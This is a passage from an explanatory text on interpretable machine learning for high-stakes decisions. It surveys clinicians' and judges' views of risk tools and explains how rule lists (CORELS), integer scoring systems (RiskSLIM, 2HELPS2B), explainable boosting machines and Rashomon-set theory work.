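Most of these studies asked about AI in general, but *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* (Stempfle, James and colleagues, 2024) showed trauma doctors three models that researchers usually class as interpretable. Of the 214 clinicians invited from 29 French trauma centres, 55 responded and only 20 completed the questionnaire.

The doctors were shown the case of a patient who might be going into shock from blood loss and who had one measurement missing. A point-based risk score, a decision tree and a logistic regression each gave a prediction. The researchers chose models of similar accuracy so that the doctors would judge each model's form rather than its performance.

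Of the 23 clinicians who rated their trust, 15 "almost" trusted the risk score, and 13 trusted the decision tree fully or almost fully. Fifteen were unsure about the logistic regression or inclined not to trust it, partly because they were unfamiliar with it. Only six respondents interpreted the regression correctly, although a statistician would call all three models readable.

Doctors and statisticians also disagreed about how to handle a missing measurement. A common remedy is to fill in the average for all patients, but nearly all the respondents said this did not help them. "Each patient is unique," one wrote. They preferred to estimate the value themselves from what they could see, and they rarely chose a more complicated statistical method that they couldn't follow. One explained that the doctor would be responsible even if the computer made the decision, so "I must be able to understand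 and justify it".

That doctor's view is close to Rudin's argument, but others were less sure. One respondent preferred random forests because a single tree is unstable, although random forests combine many trees and are much harder to read. Another found the doctor's own estimate easier to understand but wouldn't choose a method without knowing how well each one predicted.

Röber and colleagues showed their interviewees SHAP scores, a counterfactual and a set of short weighted rules, all for an invented example. The interviews suggested that clinicians may find feature scores such as SHAP unconvincing because they are simple, a quality researchers often praise.

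### What respondents mean by an explanation

Clinicians mean different things by "explainable". Four of the ten Toronto clinicians took it to mean knowing which variables were behind a prediction. Others talked about how the software displayed its results, or about knowing how the model had been developed so that they could help improve it. One senior clinician thought many features needed no long explanation, because people assume that if something is on a computer, "somebody had already figured it out".

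Some questionnaires combine these requests. *Implementation of AI in radiology* (2025) reports that 56.3% of referring physicians stressed transparency as a basis for trust, but it counts explainability and full disclosure of the training data together as transparency. A developer could provide either one without the other, and the figure doesn't show which would satisfy more physicians.

A similar ambiguity affects one of the largest recent surveys, *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* (2025), which covers 941 academic physicians. Among the 144 who had not adopted AI, 58% said one reason was that they didn't understand it well enough, and 56% distrusted its accuracy. Physicians may not understand AI because the models are opaque, in which case an interpretable model would help, or because nobody has taught them about it, in which case training might be enough.

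Developers don't always agree with clinicians about what clinicians want. In interviews for *Bridging perspectives* (2026), all the health professionals said it was important to understand how a system reaches its decisions, though they didn't need full technical details. One AI expert said clinicians really care about "whether there is clinical evidence" that the product works. Clinicians can want both an explanation and clinical evidence, as the Toronto clinicians did.

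### Judges and court staff

Research on courts relies more on interviews and observation than on questionnaires, so it often describes what people do with scores as well as what they think of them. The sociologist Angèle Christin observed and interviewed people in American criminal courts and in web newsrooms for *Algorithms in practice* (2017). In both places, she found that the algorithms' effects in practice differed from what managers intended. Staff limited those effects by ignoring the algorithms, gaming them or openly criticizing them.

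*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports that legal professionals resisted risk assessment tools partly because they felt the tools could expose their performance to monitoring and limit their discretion. Making the formula easier to read would not remove either threat. It might even make monitoring easier, since a supervisor who knows why a defendant scored low can more readily question the judge who detained him.

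Pruss's own research concerns a very simple tool, Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument. Introduced in July 2020, it adds up points for age, sex, prior convictions and a few other facts. A person under 21 gets five points for age, and a person over 49 gets none. The total runs from 0 to 18 and places the defendant in a low, typical or high category. For defendants in the low and high categories, the tool recommends that the judge seek more information, usually a presentence report.

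Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the risk assessment tool, which they called "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". Even strong supporters of risk assessment criticized the tool.

Although the formula was simple, the judges never saw how it produced its result. An earlier version had shown them the score and how the defendant compared with other people. After years of public criticism, the commission removed the most disputed parts, and the final version displays only the words "Additional Information" or "NA". The case shows that a simple public formula achieves little if judges see only its output and haven't asked for the advice. Because the final version hides the score, the case doesn't show that judges reject scores they can read.

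Pruss attributes the neglect to this redesign, poor communication with judges and differing county habits about ordering reports, rather than to individual distrust. She approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more familiar with such tools than most, so the other 71 may have paid the tool even less attention. By contrast, earlier research that Pruss cites found that judges in Virginia differed widely in their attitudes to risk assessment and their knowledge of it.

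Some judges use risk scores to protect themselves. Esthappan interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025). According to an American Bar Foundation summary, judges under pressure from heavy caseloads, legal duties and politics cited scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. Fear of blame can therefore lead a judge to rely on a score as well as to resist it. A readable score might limit this selective use, because the defence could point out when a high score came mostly from the defendant's age. It could equally give the judge more persuasive reasons for a decision already made.

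### Child-welfare workers and other public employees

There is less research on caseworkers. The most detailed study is *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), for which Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed call screeners and their supervisors in Allegheny County and watched them use the Family Screening Tool. The screeners could not see how the tool calculated its score, so they relied on their own beliefs about what it could and couldn't do.

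A major reason screeners discounted the score was that it left out context. The model uses only linked administrative records, while a screener hears what the caller says about the child and may know why an alarming entry appears in the family's file. Screeners also noticed that the tool predicted events over a period of up to two years, but they were trying to decide whether a child was safe now. They felt pressure from their organization over how they used the score.

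An interpretable model would help a screener with part of this. If she could see that past jail bookings had raised the score, and she knew that the person booked had left the household, she could reasonably discount that increase. But the model would still lack the caller's account, and its forecast would still cover two years rather than tonight. To predict the immediate risk, the county would have to choose a different outcome for the model.

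For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector Decision-Making* (2018), Michael Veale, Max Van Kleek and Reuben Binns interviewed 27 public-sector machine-learning practitioners in five countries. They found that research on transparency and fairness often did not match the problems agencies faced. For example, an agency may build a model on another agency's records, and the meaning of those records can change without warning. A caseworker reading the formula would have no reason to suspect a change, because the variable and its weight would be the same. Veale and his co-authors recommended tools for detecting such changes and ways for front-line staff to contribute what they know.

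### Which objections an interpretable model would meet

Sorting these complaints by cause shows how much of the distrust a change in the model's form could remove.

| Reason for distrust | Examples | Effect of an interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | Clinicians in Toronto and Atlanta | Removes it, if users see the model and can read it |
| Missing context | Allegheny County screeners, French trauma doctors | Shows what the model leaves out but doesn't supply it |
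| Unknown training data | Dutch and Norwegian clinicians | None, unless the developer also describes the data |
| Fear of blame | Norwegian laboratory staff, French trauma doctors | Makes a decision easier to justify but doesn't change who is liable |
| Threat to professional judgement | American court staff, Norwegian laboratory staff | Makes disagreement easier but doesn't protect discretion or skill |

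Only the first complaint is purely about opacity. An interpretable model partly addresses the complaint about missing context, but a list of inputs would provide some of the same benefit.

The last row is closest to Meehl's explanation of why experts reject formulas. In the French survey, respondents trusted the risk score more than the other models, but one objected, "I'm not dealing with numbers, but with a patient!" No formula would answer that objection, because it is to deciding by numbers at all.

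### Stated preferences and actual use

In *Physician Understanding, Explainability, and Trust in a Hypothetical Machine Learning Risk Calculator* (2020), William Diprose and colleagues gave physicians a case with an uncertain diagnosis and three versions of a risk calculator's output, one without an explanation and two with different post hoc explanations. Most of the physicians (88%) preferred the explained versions, but the explanations made no clear difference to what they said they would do for the patient.

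Even that result concerns stated intentions, and only 170 of the 1,315 physicians contacted completed the survey. Low participation is common in this research. Eighteen of the 26 clinicians invited to the Dutch interviews on information needs declined, and fewer than one in ten of the invited French clinicians finished the questionnaire. People who volunteer to discuss AI probably have stronger opinions about it than their colleagues, and the Toronto researchers chose clinicians who already knew about machine learning. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how common each view is, but the interviews are still useful for identifying which objections exist.

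Surveys about existing calculators come closer to measuring behaviour, because doctors report what they already do. *Antiseizure medication withdrawal risk estimation and recommendations* (2023) asked neurologists about an online calculator that helps them decide whether a patient can stop taking epilepsy drugs. Of 279 respondents, 54% never used it. The most common barriers were doubts about its accuracy (44%), its absence from the medical record system (41%) and uncertainty about whether it applied to a given patient (40%). More than a third hadn't known it existed.

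Surgeons interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators* (2025) said they should use risk calculators more often than they did. They were less inclined to consult one once they had chosen a treatment, though they valued it as support for an estimate they had already made. A calculator used this way is unlikely to change a decision, even if it shows clearly how it calculated the risk.

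Some doctors will accept a model they don't understand. In *Physicians' Perceptions of Clinical Decision Support to Treat Patients With Heart Failure* (2023), emergency physicians generally welcomed risk estimates from machine learning despite knowing little about how the models worked. A few worried about bias, but none said this concern would stop them from using the system. Several trusted their department's leaders to adopt new technology sensibly, and some felt more comfortable because they knew the researchers.

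## How models with few variables and visible reasons are built

Point-based scores like the one French trauma doctors trusted most date back almost a century. Experts made the first ones by hand. Computers can now search for the rules or points that best fit past cases, though the results often resemble what an experienced judge or doctor might have written.

### Scores made by hand

The American sociologist Ernest Burgess developed the 1928 parole formula by studying 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois prisons. He used 21 facts about each person, such as the type of crime, age and number of earlier offences, and added up a score in which every fact counted equally. Critics objected almost immediately that some facts predict parole violations much better than others.

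Doctors made similar scores for use at the bedside. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) reprints a well-known example, CHADS₂, which estimates the yearly risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A panel of experts chose its items and points. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over earn one point each, and an earlier stroke or "mini-stroke" earns two. A 78-year-old woman with diabetes and none of the other conditions has 2 points and a risk of 4.0%. With an earlier stroke as well, she would have 4 points and a risk of 8.5%.

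A doctor can see how much each fact counts toward the score, but can't tell from it whether the panel chose the best items or the best points. Ustun and Rudin point out that if a handmade score predicts badly, its makers can't tell whether they took a bad shortcut in building it or required a model too simple for the problem.

### Two ways of imitating an expert

A computer can imitate an expert's style by producing a short rule of the kind an expert might write, while learning the rule's content from what happened to past defendants or patients. It can also learn to imitate the expert's decisions about those people, whether or not the decisions were right.

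Lewis Goldberg tried the second approach on the 29 clinicians he had compared with a simple formula, as described earlier. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) sets out the conditions under which a formula that imitates a clinician will diagnose patients better than the clinician does. The formula can do better because people are inconsistent. A tired psychologist may give different diagnoses to two patients with identical test results. A formula fitted to hundreds of her judgements captures the weight she usually gives each result and applies it every time, so her lapses largely cancel out.

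An expert's consistent biases don't cancel out when a formula is trained on their judgments. Suppose a parole officer tends to rate recent immigrants as riskier, although they break parole no more often than anyone else. A formula trained on his ratings will learn the same penalty and apply it more consistently than he does. A formula trained on parole outcomes would give immigrant status no weight, unless officers also report immigrants for minor violations that they overlook in other people.

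Copying an expert's decisions with a weighted sum can also lose some of the expert's knowledge. In the 29-clinician data, when the true diagnosis differed from the prediction of a weighted sum of test results, the clinicians' judgements tended to differ from it in the same direction, so they had noticed something useful that the formula left out.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes doubted that the experts' particular weights mattered much. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he noted that formulas fitted to outcomes and formulas fitted to judges' predictions had both beaten human judges. He argued that linear formulas with random weights do so too, as long as each variable counts in the right direction. If he was right, the formula that imitated a clinician succeeded mainly by adding up sensible facts consistently. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models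 in Decision Making*, Dawes later classed weights copied from a judge or chosen by intuition as "improper", because neither method optimizes the weights for predicting the outcome.

Most modern interpretable models for courts and hospitals look handmade but are not built by hand. Rudin wants models of this kind to come from a full search of the data. A model's appearance can mislead people about how it was built. Experts designed COMPAS, while an algorithm produced the three-line rule that Rudin offers as an alternative.

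### Rule lists

That rule comes from CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, a program described by Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. They ran it on ProPublica's records of defendants in Broward County, and it produced this list for predicting a new arrest within two years:

- If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
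- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The user reads from the top and stops at the first rule that applies. The first rule applies to a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, so the prediction is arrest. A 35-year-old woman with three prior offences is too old for the first two rules, and the third requires more than three prior offences, so she reaches the last line and the prediction is no arrest.

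Anyone can see what decided these two cases and object to it. The young man's lawyer could argue that a court shouldn't hold his age and sex against him when he has no record. According to Rudin, including sex in the model is optional. The lawyer could also ask how high his risk is, because the list doesn't give a percentage. Each CORELS rule predicts the outcome that was more common among the past defendants it applied to, so "predict arrest" could mean a risk of 51% or 95%.

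A short list also leaves fewer chances for clerical mistakes. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms with 130 entries (73%, to be exact) will contain an error. The share would be 23% with 26 items, which she and her co-authors later accepted as the maximum for the COMPAS violence score, and 3% with the three facts in the rule list.

#### What the program tries to minimize

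CORELS gives every possible list a total, and the lowest total wins:

total = share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ (lambda) is the penalty for each extra rule. If it is 0.01, an extra rule counts against the model as much as misclassifying another 1% of past cases.

Suppose the best three-rule list gets 34.0% of past cases wrong. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, its total is 0.340 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.370. A fourth rule would cut the errors to 33.4% but raise the total to 0.334 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.374, so CORELS keeps the shorter list. The fourth rule would correct six mistakes per 1,000 past defendants, and it would have to correct more than ten to lower the total.

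With λ at 0.005, the totals would be 0.355 for three rules and 0.354 for four, so the longer list would be chosen. Whoever builds the model has to set λ by deciding how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list, because the data can't determine the right value. A judge or a defendant might choose differently.

#### How the search avoids trying everything

The program starts with a set of candidate conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male", and looks for the best selection in the best order. With 100 conditions there are 970,200 possible lists of three rules and about nine billion lists of five. Older programs avoid searching all these lists by picking the best first condition, then the best second one, and so on, without revising earlier choices. Rudin complains that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

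CORELS can revise earlier rules, but it avoids testing most lists by proving that they can't beat the best one found so far. Suppose the best total, meaning the error rate plus 0.01 per rule, is 0.370, and the program is looking at a list that begins with two rules that misclassify 36% of all defendants. Later rules can't correct these mistakes, because the first rule that applies to a defendant determines the prediction. The total will therefore be at least 0.36 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.38, which is worse than 0.370. The program can discard every list that begins with these two rules, including 9,506 lists of four rules and more than 900,000 lists of five.

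Angelino and colleagues prove several more shortcuts of this kind. A rule that applies to 0.5% of defendants can correct the predictions for at most 0.5% of them, so it cannot offset a penalty of 1%. Two lists that contain the same conditions in a different order apply to the same people, so the program extends only the more accurate one. Without this last shortcut, the program could not solve most problems of a reasonable size.

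Once CORELS has checked or ruled out every rule list, it has proved that none is better than the one it found. It usually finds that list within seconds and finishes the proof in about ten minutes. The proof should matter to judges and buyers of risk tools because it lets them tell whether a bad result comes from a poor search or from the limits of short rule lists. On the Broward County data, the best list was about as accurate as COMPAS.

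The proof applies only to the past cases, the chosen conditions and the chosen λ, so the list still needs testing on new people. Angelino and colleagues also warn against using these lists to make policy, partly because the lists don't account for some mistakes being worse than others. Wrongly predicting a rearrest and failing to predict one add the same amount to the total, though few courts would consider them equally bad.

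### Scoring systems

A scoring system gives the percentage that the rule list lacks. Ustun and Rudin built a program called RiskSLIM that chooses the variables and the points together. It minimizes

total = average logistic loss + C₀ × number of variables used

and it may use only whole-number points within a set range, such as −5 to 5. The constant C₀ is the price of an extra variable, as λ is the price of an extra rule.

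Logistic loss measures how wrong a predicted risk was, and it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a model predicts an 88% risk and the event happens, the loss is about 0.13. If the event doesn't happen, the loss is about 2.1, more than sixteen times as much. A model can keep its average loss low only by predicting risks close to the true frequencies, so minimizing the loss tends to produce good calibration as well as a good ranking.

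#### Why not just round a regression?

People usually make a scoring system by fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding its weights. Suppose the regression gives 1.0 for having five or more prior arrests, 0.4 for being under 25 and 0.2 for being unemployed, with a starting value of −1. Someone with all three has a total of 0.6, which the logistic formula converts to a risk of 65%. Someone with none has a total of −1 and a risk of 27%.

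Rounding to the nearest whole number leaves 1, 0 and 0, so age and employment drop out of the score. To prevent this, developers often multiply all the numbers by the same factor before rounding. Multiplying by 5 gives points of 5, 2 and 1, and a starting value of −5. People stay in the same order, but their predicted risks become more extreme. The risk for the person with all three facts rises from 65% to 95%, and the risk for the person with none falls from 27% to below 1%.

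A third method turns every weight into plus or minus one, much as Burgess did. Ustun and Rudin tested all three on the records of 22,530 released prisoners, with at most five variables allowed:

| Method | AUC | Average gap between predicted and actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Round to the nearest whole number | 0.555 | 7.3 points |
| Multiply, then round | 0.692 | 24.2 points |
| Turn every weight into +1 or −1 | 0.698 | 21.8 points |
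| RiskSLIM | 0.699 | 2.4 points |

Burgess's method ranks people almost exactly as well as RiskSLIM, so an agency that only wants to know whom to see first would lose very little by using it. The risk percentages differ more, and they matter to a judge or doctor deciding whether a risk is high enough to act on. Adjusting the percentages afterwards helps, but it can't restore a variable that rounding removed. In practice, experts also check and adjust the points by hand, which the test left out, so real handmade scores may be better than those in the first three rows.

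#### One patient's seizure risk

RiskSLIM also produced 2HELPS2B, a score for the risk of seizures in intensive care. Some patients with brain injuries have seizures that nobody can see from the bedside, so doctors monitor the brain's electrical activity with an EEG. The score was built from 5,427 EEG recordings from 41 hospitals, with 87 possible variables. One patient in eight went on to have a seizure. The doctors allowed no more than six variables and ruled out any points that contradicted medical knowledge, such as points that would lower the risk for patients with past seizures.

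The name is a reminder of the six items, as The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, explains:

| Part of the name | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | Any repeating EEG pattern faster than two cycles a second (2 Hz) | 1 |
| E | Occasional epilepsy-like discharges | 1 |
| L | Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently | 1 |
| P | "Plus" features, meaning extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
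| S | A previous seizure | 1 |
| 2B | Brief rhythmic discharges that may themselves be small seizures | 2 |

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

The last item is worth two points because it is a strong warning sign of seizures. Only 3.2% of the patients had these discharges, but 69% of that group had seizures, according to *BIRDs (Brief Potentially Ictal Rhythmic Discharges) watching during EEG monitoring*.

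A doctor might use the score for a woman in intensive care after a head injury. Her EEG shows discharges on the left side of the brain that repeat 2.5 times a second, which earns one point for L and one for 2H. Her notes mention a seizure last year, which adds a point for S. Her total is 3, which means a risk of 50%. If her husband then explains that she had fainted last year, not had a seizure, the doctor removes that point and the risk falls to 27%. If the EEG later shows brief rhythmic discharges, the total rises to 4 and the risk to 73%. The doctor can make these corrections in her head and see exactly how much each one changes the risk.

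The percentages come from the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − points)), so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This is why some of the same percentages appear in the five-line rearrest score described earlier.

The doctors later asked for a score that was quicker to use, with at most four variables and fewer EEG patterns to check. The best score that met all their conditions had an AUC of 0.801, compared with 0.819 for 2HELPS2B. A fifth variable would have raised the AUC to 0.816, but checking it would have taken the doctors more time. Because RiskSLIM had proved that no better four-variable score existed for the data, Ustun and Rudin could tell the doctors how much their conditions lowered the AUC. The best rounding method reached an AUC of only about 0.75, and a team using only rounding might have wrongly blamed the conditions for the low result.

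### Additive models

Points and rules treat people on either side of a cutoff very differently. A patient's CHADS₂ score goes up on her 75th birthday, though her body has hardly changed since the day before. A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces the points with curves:

log-odds of the event = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(next variable) + …

Each f is a curve that can rise, fall or level off, and the log-odds are on the same scale as the totals in the scoring systems above. Suppose the constant is −2, which on its own means a risk of 12%. If a patient's age adds 0.7 and her blood pressure adds 0.3, her total is −1 and her risk is 27%. A scoring system is a simple GAM in which every curve is a step function with whole-number jumps. As a rule of thumb, Rudin and colleagues recommend scoring systems when people need to memorize the model, rule lists for categories that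 combine in complicated ways, and GAMs for continuous measurements and large collections of medical records.

#### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

Statisticians used to fit the curves with splines, which are smooth by design. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) instead builds them from thousands of tiny decision trees. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure.

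The program starts by giving everyone the same prediction and measures the errors. It then fits a small tree that uses only age. If the predictions are too low for patients over 70, for example, the program raises them slightly. The next tree uses only blood pressure to reduce the errors that remain. After using each variable once, the program returns to age and goes through the variables again. It stops when more trees no longer improve predictions for patients set aside for checking. It also repeats the process on different samples of the data and averages the results.

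Each tree uses one variable, so the program can add up all the trees that use age and draw the sum as a single curve. The finished model may contain thousands of trees, but the doctor sees one graph per variable, and together these graphs show the whole model.

#### Reading a curve

Chang and colleagues trained an EBM to predict deaths in intensive care. One of its curves shows how the predicted risk of death changes with the PF ratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs move oxygen into the blood. The risk drops sharply at a ratio of exactly 332 and then returns to the general trend. Nothing in the human body could explain why 332 would be so much safer than the values next to it.

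Doctors usually don't measure the ratio in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled these gaps with the average, 332, a method the French trauma doctors rejected. Most patients with that value had seemed too well to need the test, so risk dropped at 332. The spline model couldn't fit that sudden drop. Its curve bent across the range from about 300 to 600, and it underestimated the risk of patients who really had those values.

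The EBM's curve for blood pressure has similar dips near 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors intervene when a patient reaches a round number. Like the pneumonia patients with asthma, these patients did better because of their treatment. A doctor who took the curve as medical advice would draw a dangerous conclusion, but someone who knows how hospitals collect their data will find it very useful for seeing what the model has learned.

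#### When two variables work together

A plain GAM can't represent a variable whose effect depends on another variable. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) illustrates this with bicycle rentals, which peak during the morning and evening commutes on working days and around midday on days off. A GAM has only one curve for the hour of the day, so it averages the two patterns and describes neither kind of day correctly.

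Many EBMs solve this by adding terms for pairs of variables, shown as coloured maps. These terms make predictions more accurate but the model harder to read. In the bicycle example, finding the effect of the hour would require combining one curve with seven maps. The paper's alternative is to draw separate curves for separate situations, here one for working days and one for days off. In a small study, 25 participants answered questions about the graphs more accurately with these curves than with the maps, but the study did not test decisions about people.

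### Where readable models mislead

Every curve in a GAM accurately shows how the model uses a variable, but it may misrepresent how that variable relates to the outcome in the real world. This happens mainly because variables carry overlapping information, which also makes importance rankings unstable.

Suppose a hospital records each patient's blood pressure twice, a minute apart, and the two readings are always identical. Together they add 0.2 to the log-odds for every 10 units of pressure. The model could assign all 0.2 to the first reading, 0.1 to each, or +0.5 to the first and −0.3 to the second. All three versions make the same predictions, but in the last, a high second reading would appear to protect the patient.

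Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that the overlap doesn't have to be perfect. In an artificial dataset where three variables directly affect the outcome, replacing one of them with a variable used to generate it raised the prediction error only from 0.528 to 0.539. A reader of the second model would see a clear curve for a variable with no direct effect on the outcome. Some programs try to prevent this by penalizing curves that rise and fall together, but Zhang and colleagues find that the curves can still depend on each other in less obvious ways. They leave the choice of variables to experts in the field and suggest showing them several good models instead of one.

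Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of GAM on the Broward County data to predict reoffending. The models were about equally accurate, but one showed almost no effect of race and another showed a strong one. A longer stay in jail went with a higher risk in some models but not in others. Someone who checked only one of these models for racial bias could have confidently reached the opposite conclusion from someone who checked another.

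The model with almost no race effect was a version of the EBM that, at each step, updates the effect of whichever variable helps most, instead of giving each one a turn. It therefore relies on a few strong variables. If these are correlated with race, they can absorb its effect, which flattens the race curve without making the model fairer. Chang and colleagues prefer the ordinary EBM for finding bias because it spreads the effects over all the variables and makes weak ones visible. They admit there is no easy way to tell which version is closer to the real causes.

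A model with few variables is easier to check by hand, but it may leave out facts that matter mainly to small groups. In census data on income, the version with fewer effective variables had a 5% higher prediction error overall, but a 19% higher error for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". The pattern was less clear in the Broward County data, where the error rose by 6% for the 31 Asian defendants and fell by 2% for the 11 Native American defendants. These groups are so small that neither figure is reliable.

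### The cost of building them

A company can train a black box on clean data with standard software in an afternoon. Interpretable models often take longer, because requiring whole-number points and short lists makes the search for a good model much harder. Ustun and Rudin ran a standard optimization method for six hours on an artificial problem with 20 variables and still got a poor scoring model. Their own method found a good one in nine minutes and the best one in just under four hours. It took no more than 20 minutes on each of their real datasets, although for several it didn't finish proving that its answer was the best. Overlapping variables also slow the search, because they create many equally good answers.

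The human work may be a bigger burden than the computing. A readable model tends to reveal faults in the data, such as the odd drop at 332, which someone then has to fix. Rudin and colleagues say this is one reason interpretable models take longer to put into use, though they think the result is a better model. The builders must also find out what "interpretable" means to the people who will use the score, which can take several rounds of discussion. The seizure team had to turn the doctors' wishes into 20 extra mathematical constraints.

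Rudin thinks this effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, because an analyst's time costs less than using a flawed model. She acknowledges that many organizations don't employ anyone trained to do the work. A county welfare office may find it easier to buy a black box than to hire such a person, even if a readable model would serve its caseworkers just as well.

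## Theory: when a simple model can match a complex one

A model that uses five facts often predicts only slightly worse than one that uses a hundred. Mathematical work explains why, and also shows when the loss of accuracy will be large and who it is likely to affect.

### Why rough weights work

One explanation goes back to 1938, when the statistician Wilks pointed out that different weighted sums of the same variables usually agree closely. Dawes built on this in his 1979 article on "improper" linear models, whose weights are not fitted to the outcome. He and a colleague, Corrigan, had published work on such models in 1974, using data from earlier studies with the variables put on a common scale. They decided in advance only whether each variable counted for or against the outcome, and had a computer choose the weights at random, 10,000 times per dataset. They also tried equal weights.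 The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with the outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| What people predicted | Human judges | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
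| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights did clearly better for the psychiatric patients, where the researchers had 861 cases and 11 test scores. For the Illinois students, they had only 90 cases and 10 variables, and equal weights did better. Dawes put the turning point at about 15 to 20 cases per variable. An agency with thousands of records therefore has less reason to use equal weights, especially if it needs percentages as well as a ranking.

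Random weights do so well because accuracy changes slowly around the best weights, a pattern Dawes calls a "flat maximum". Suppose two unrelated variables, measured on the same scale, predict an outcome best with weights of 2 and 1, and the resulting score has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome. Other weights give these results:

| Weights | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|
| 2 and 1 (best) | 0.50 |
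| 1 and 1 | 0.47 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.45 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.40 |
| 2 and −1 | 0.30 |

Leaving out the weaker variable lowers the result by only 0.05, and would lower it less if the two variables overlapped, because the stronger one would carry some of the weaker one's information. Counting a variable in the wrong direction lowers it far more. Experts usually know the right direction, which is why Dawes thought they should choose the variables and let a formula add them up.

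In one of his examples, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios they had asked for to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right about 74% of the time on average, while predictions from a single ratio, assets to liabilities, were right 80% of the time.

### Many good models, perhaps including a simple one

Dawes's result covers weighted sums. A more general argument starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

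Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn the observation into something measurable. Let F be all the models of some type, such as decision trees up to a certain depth, and let L(f) be the average error of model f on past cases. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin ε of the lowest:

Rashomon set = all f in F with L(f) ≤ (lowest L in F) + ε

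If the best tree misclassifies 34% of defendants and ε is one percentage point, every tree that misclassifies at most 35% belongs to the Rashomon set. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that are in this set.

A large ratio makes it more likely that some good model is also simple. Suppose F contains 100,000 models, of which 1,000 are good, and someone picks 526 at random to stand for the simple ones. The chance that none of the 526 is good is about 0.5%. If only 100 models in F were good, that chance would be about 59%.

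People don't choose readable models at random, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge, and "simple" in this theorem means only that the models come from a smaller collection. The readable models might therefore all be in a part of F where no model predicts well. To rule that out, Semenova and colleagues use a second argument, which assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it and that a small change in a model's predictions causes only a small change in its error. Under these assumptions, the simple model is nearly as accurate as the complex one.

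The first assumption is easy to meet with one variable. If the risk of rearrest falls smoothly from 50% to 10% with age, four age bands can match it to within five percentage points everywhere. With five variables, four bands for each produce 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to read. But if the variables' effects add together, a model can describe the same grid with 20 numbers, one for each band. Whether a simple model can closely match a complex one therefore depends largely on how the variables combine.

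Most of these conditions are hard to check on real data, partly because the Rashomon set that matters most depends on performance on future cases. Rudin and colleagues recommend checking indirectly by running several very different methods, such as logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, and seeing whether they perform about equally. If they do, the Rashomon set is probably large and a readable model is worth searching for. Similar performance is only correlated with a large Rashomon set, so the agency still has to find the model and test it.

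### Why noise helps simple models

Rearrest depends partly on events that no record contains, such as whether a man finds work or meets a police patrol. This randomness, or noise, limits the accuracy of every model. Suppose one model correctly predicts everyone who would be rearrested if chance played no part, and a simpler one is right in 90% of cases. Chance then reverses some of the outcomes.

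| Outcomes reversed by chance | Perfect model | Simple model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| 20% | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| 40% | 60% | 58% | 2 points |

The gap narrows because some of the simple model's wrong predictions become correct by chance. With ε at three points, the simple model is outside the Rashomon set in the first two rows and inside it in the last.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how noise also leads analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes measured error less stable. In samples of 1,000 people, an error rate of 10% typically varies by about 0.9 percentage points, and one of 30% by about 1.4. A flexible model then fits chance patterns in the past cases and does worse on new ones. An analyst who tests it on cases held back from training will notice this and switch to a simpler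 type of model, such as shallower trees. A larger share of shallow trees than of deep ones are good, because each extra level adds far more bad trees than good ones.

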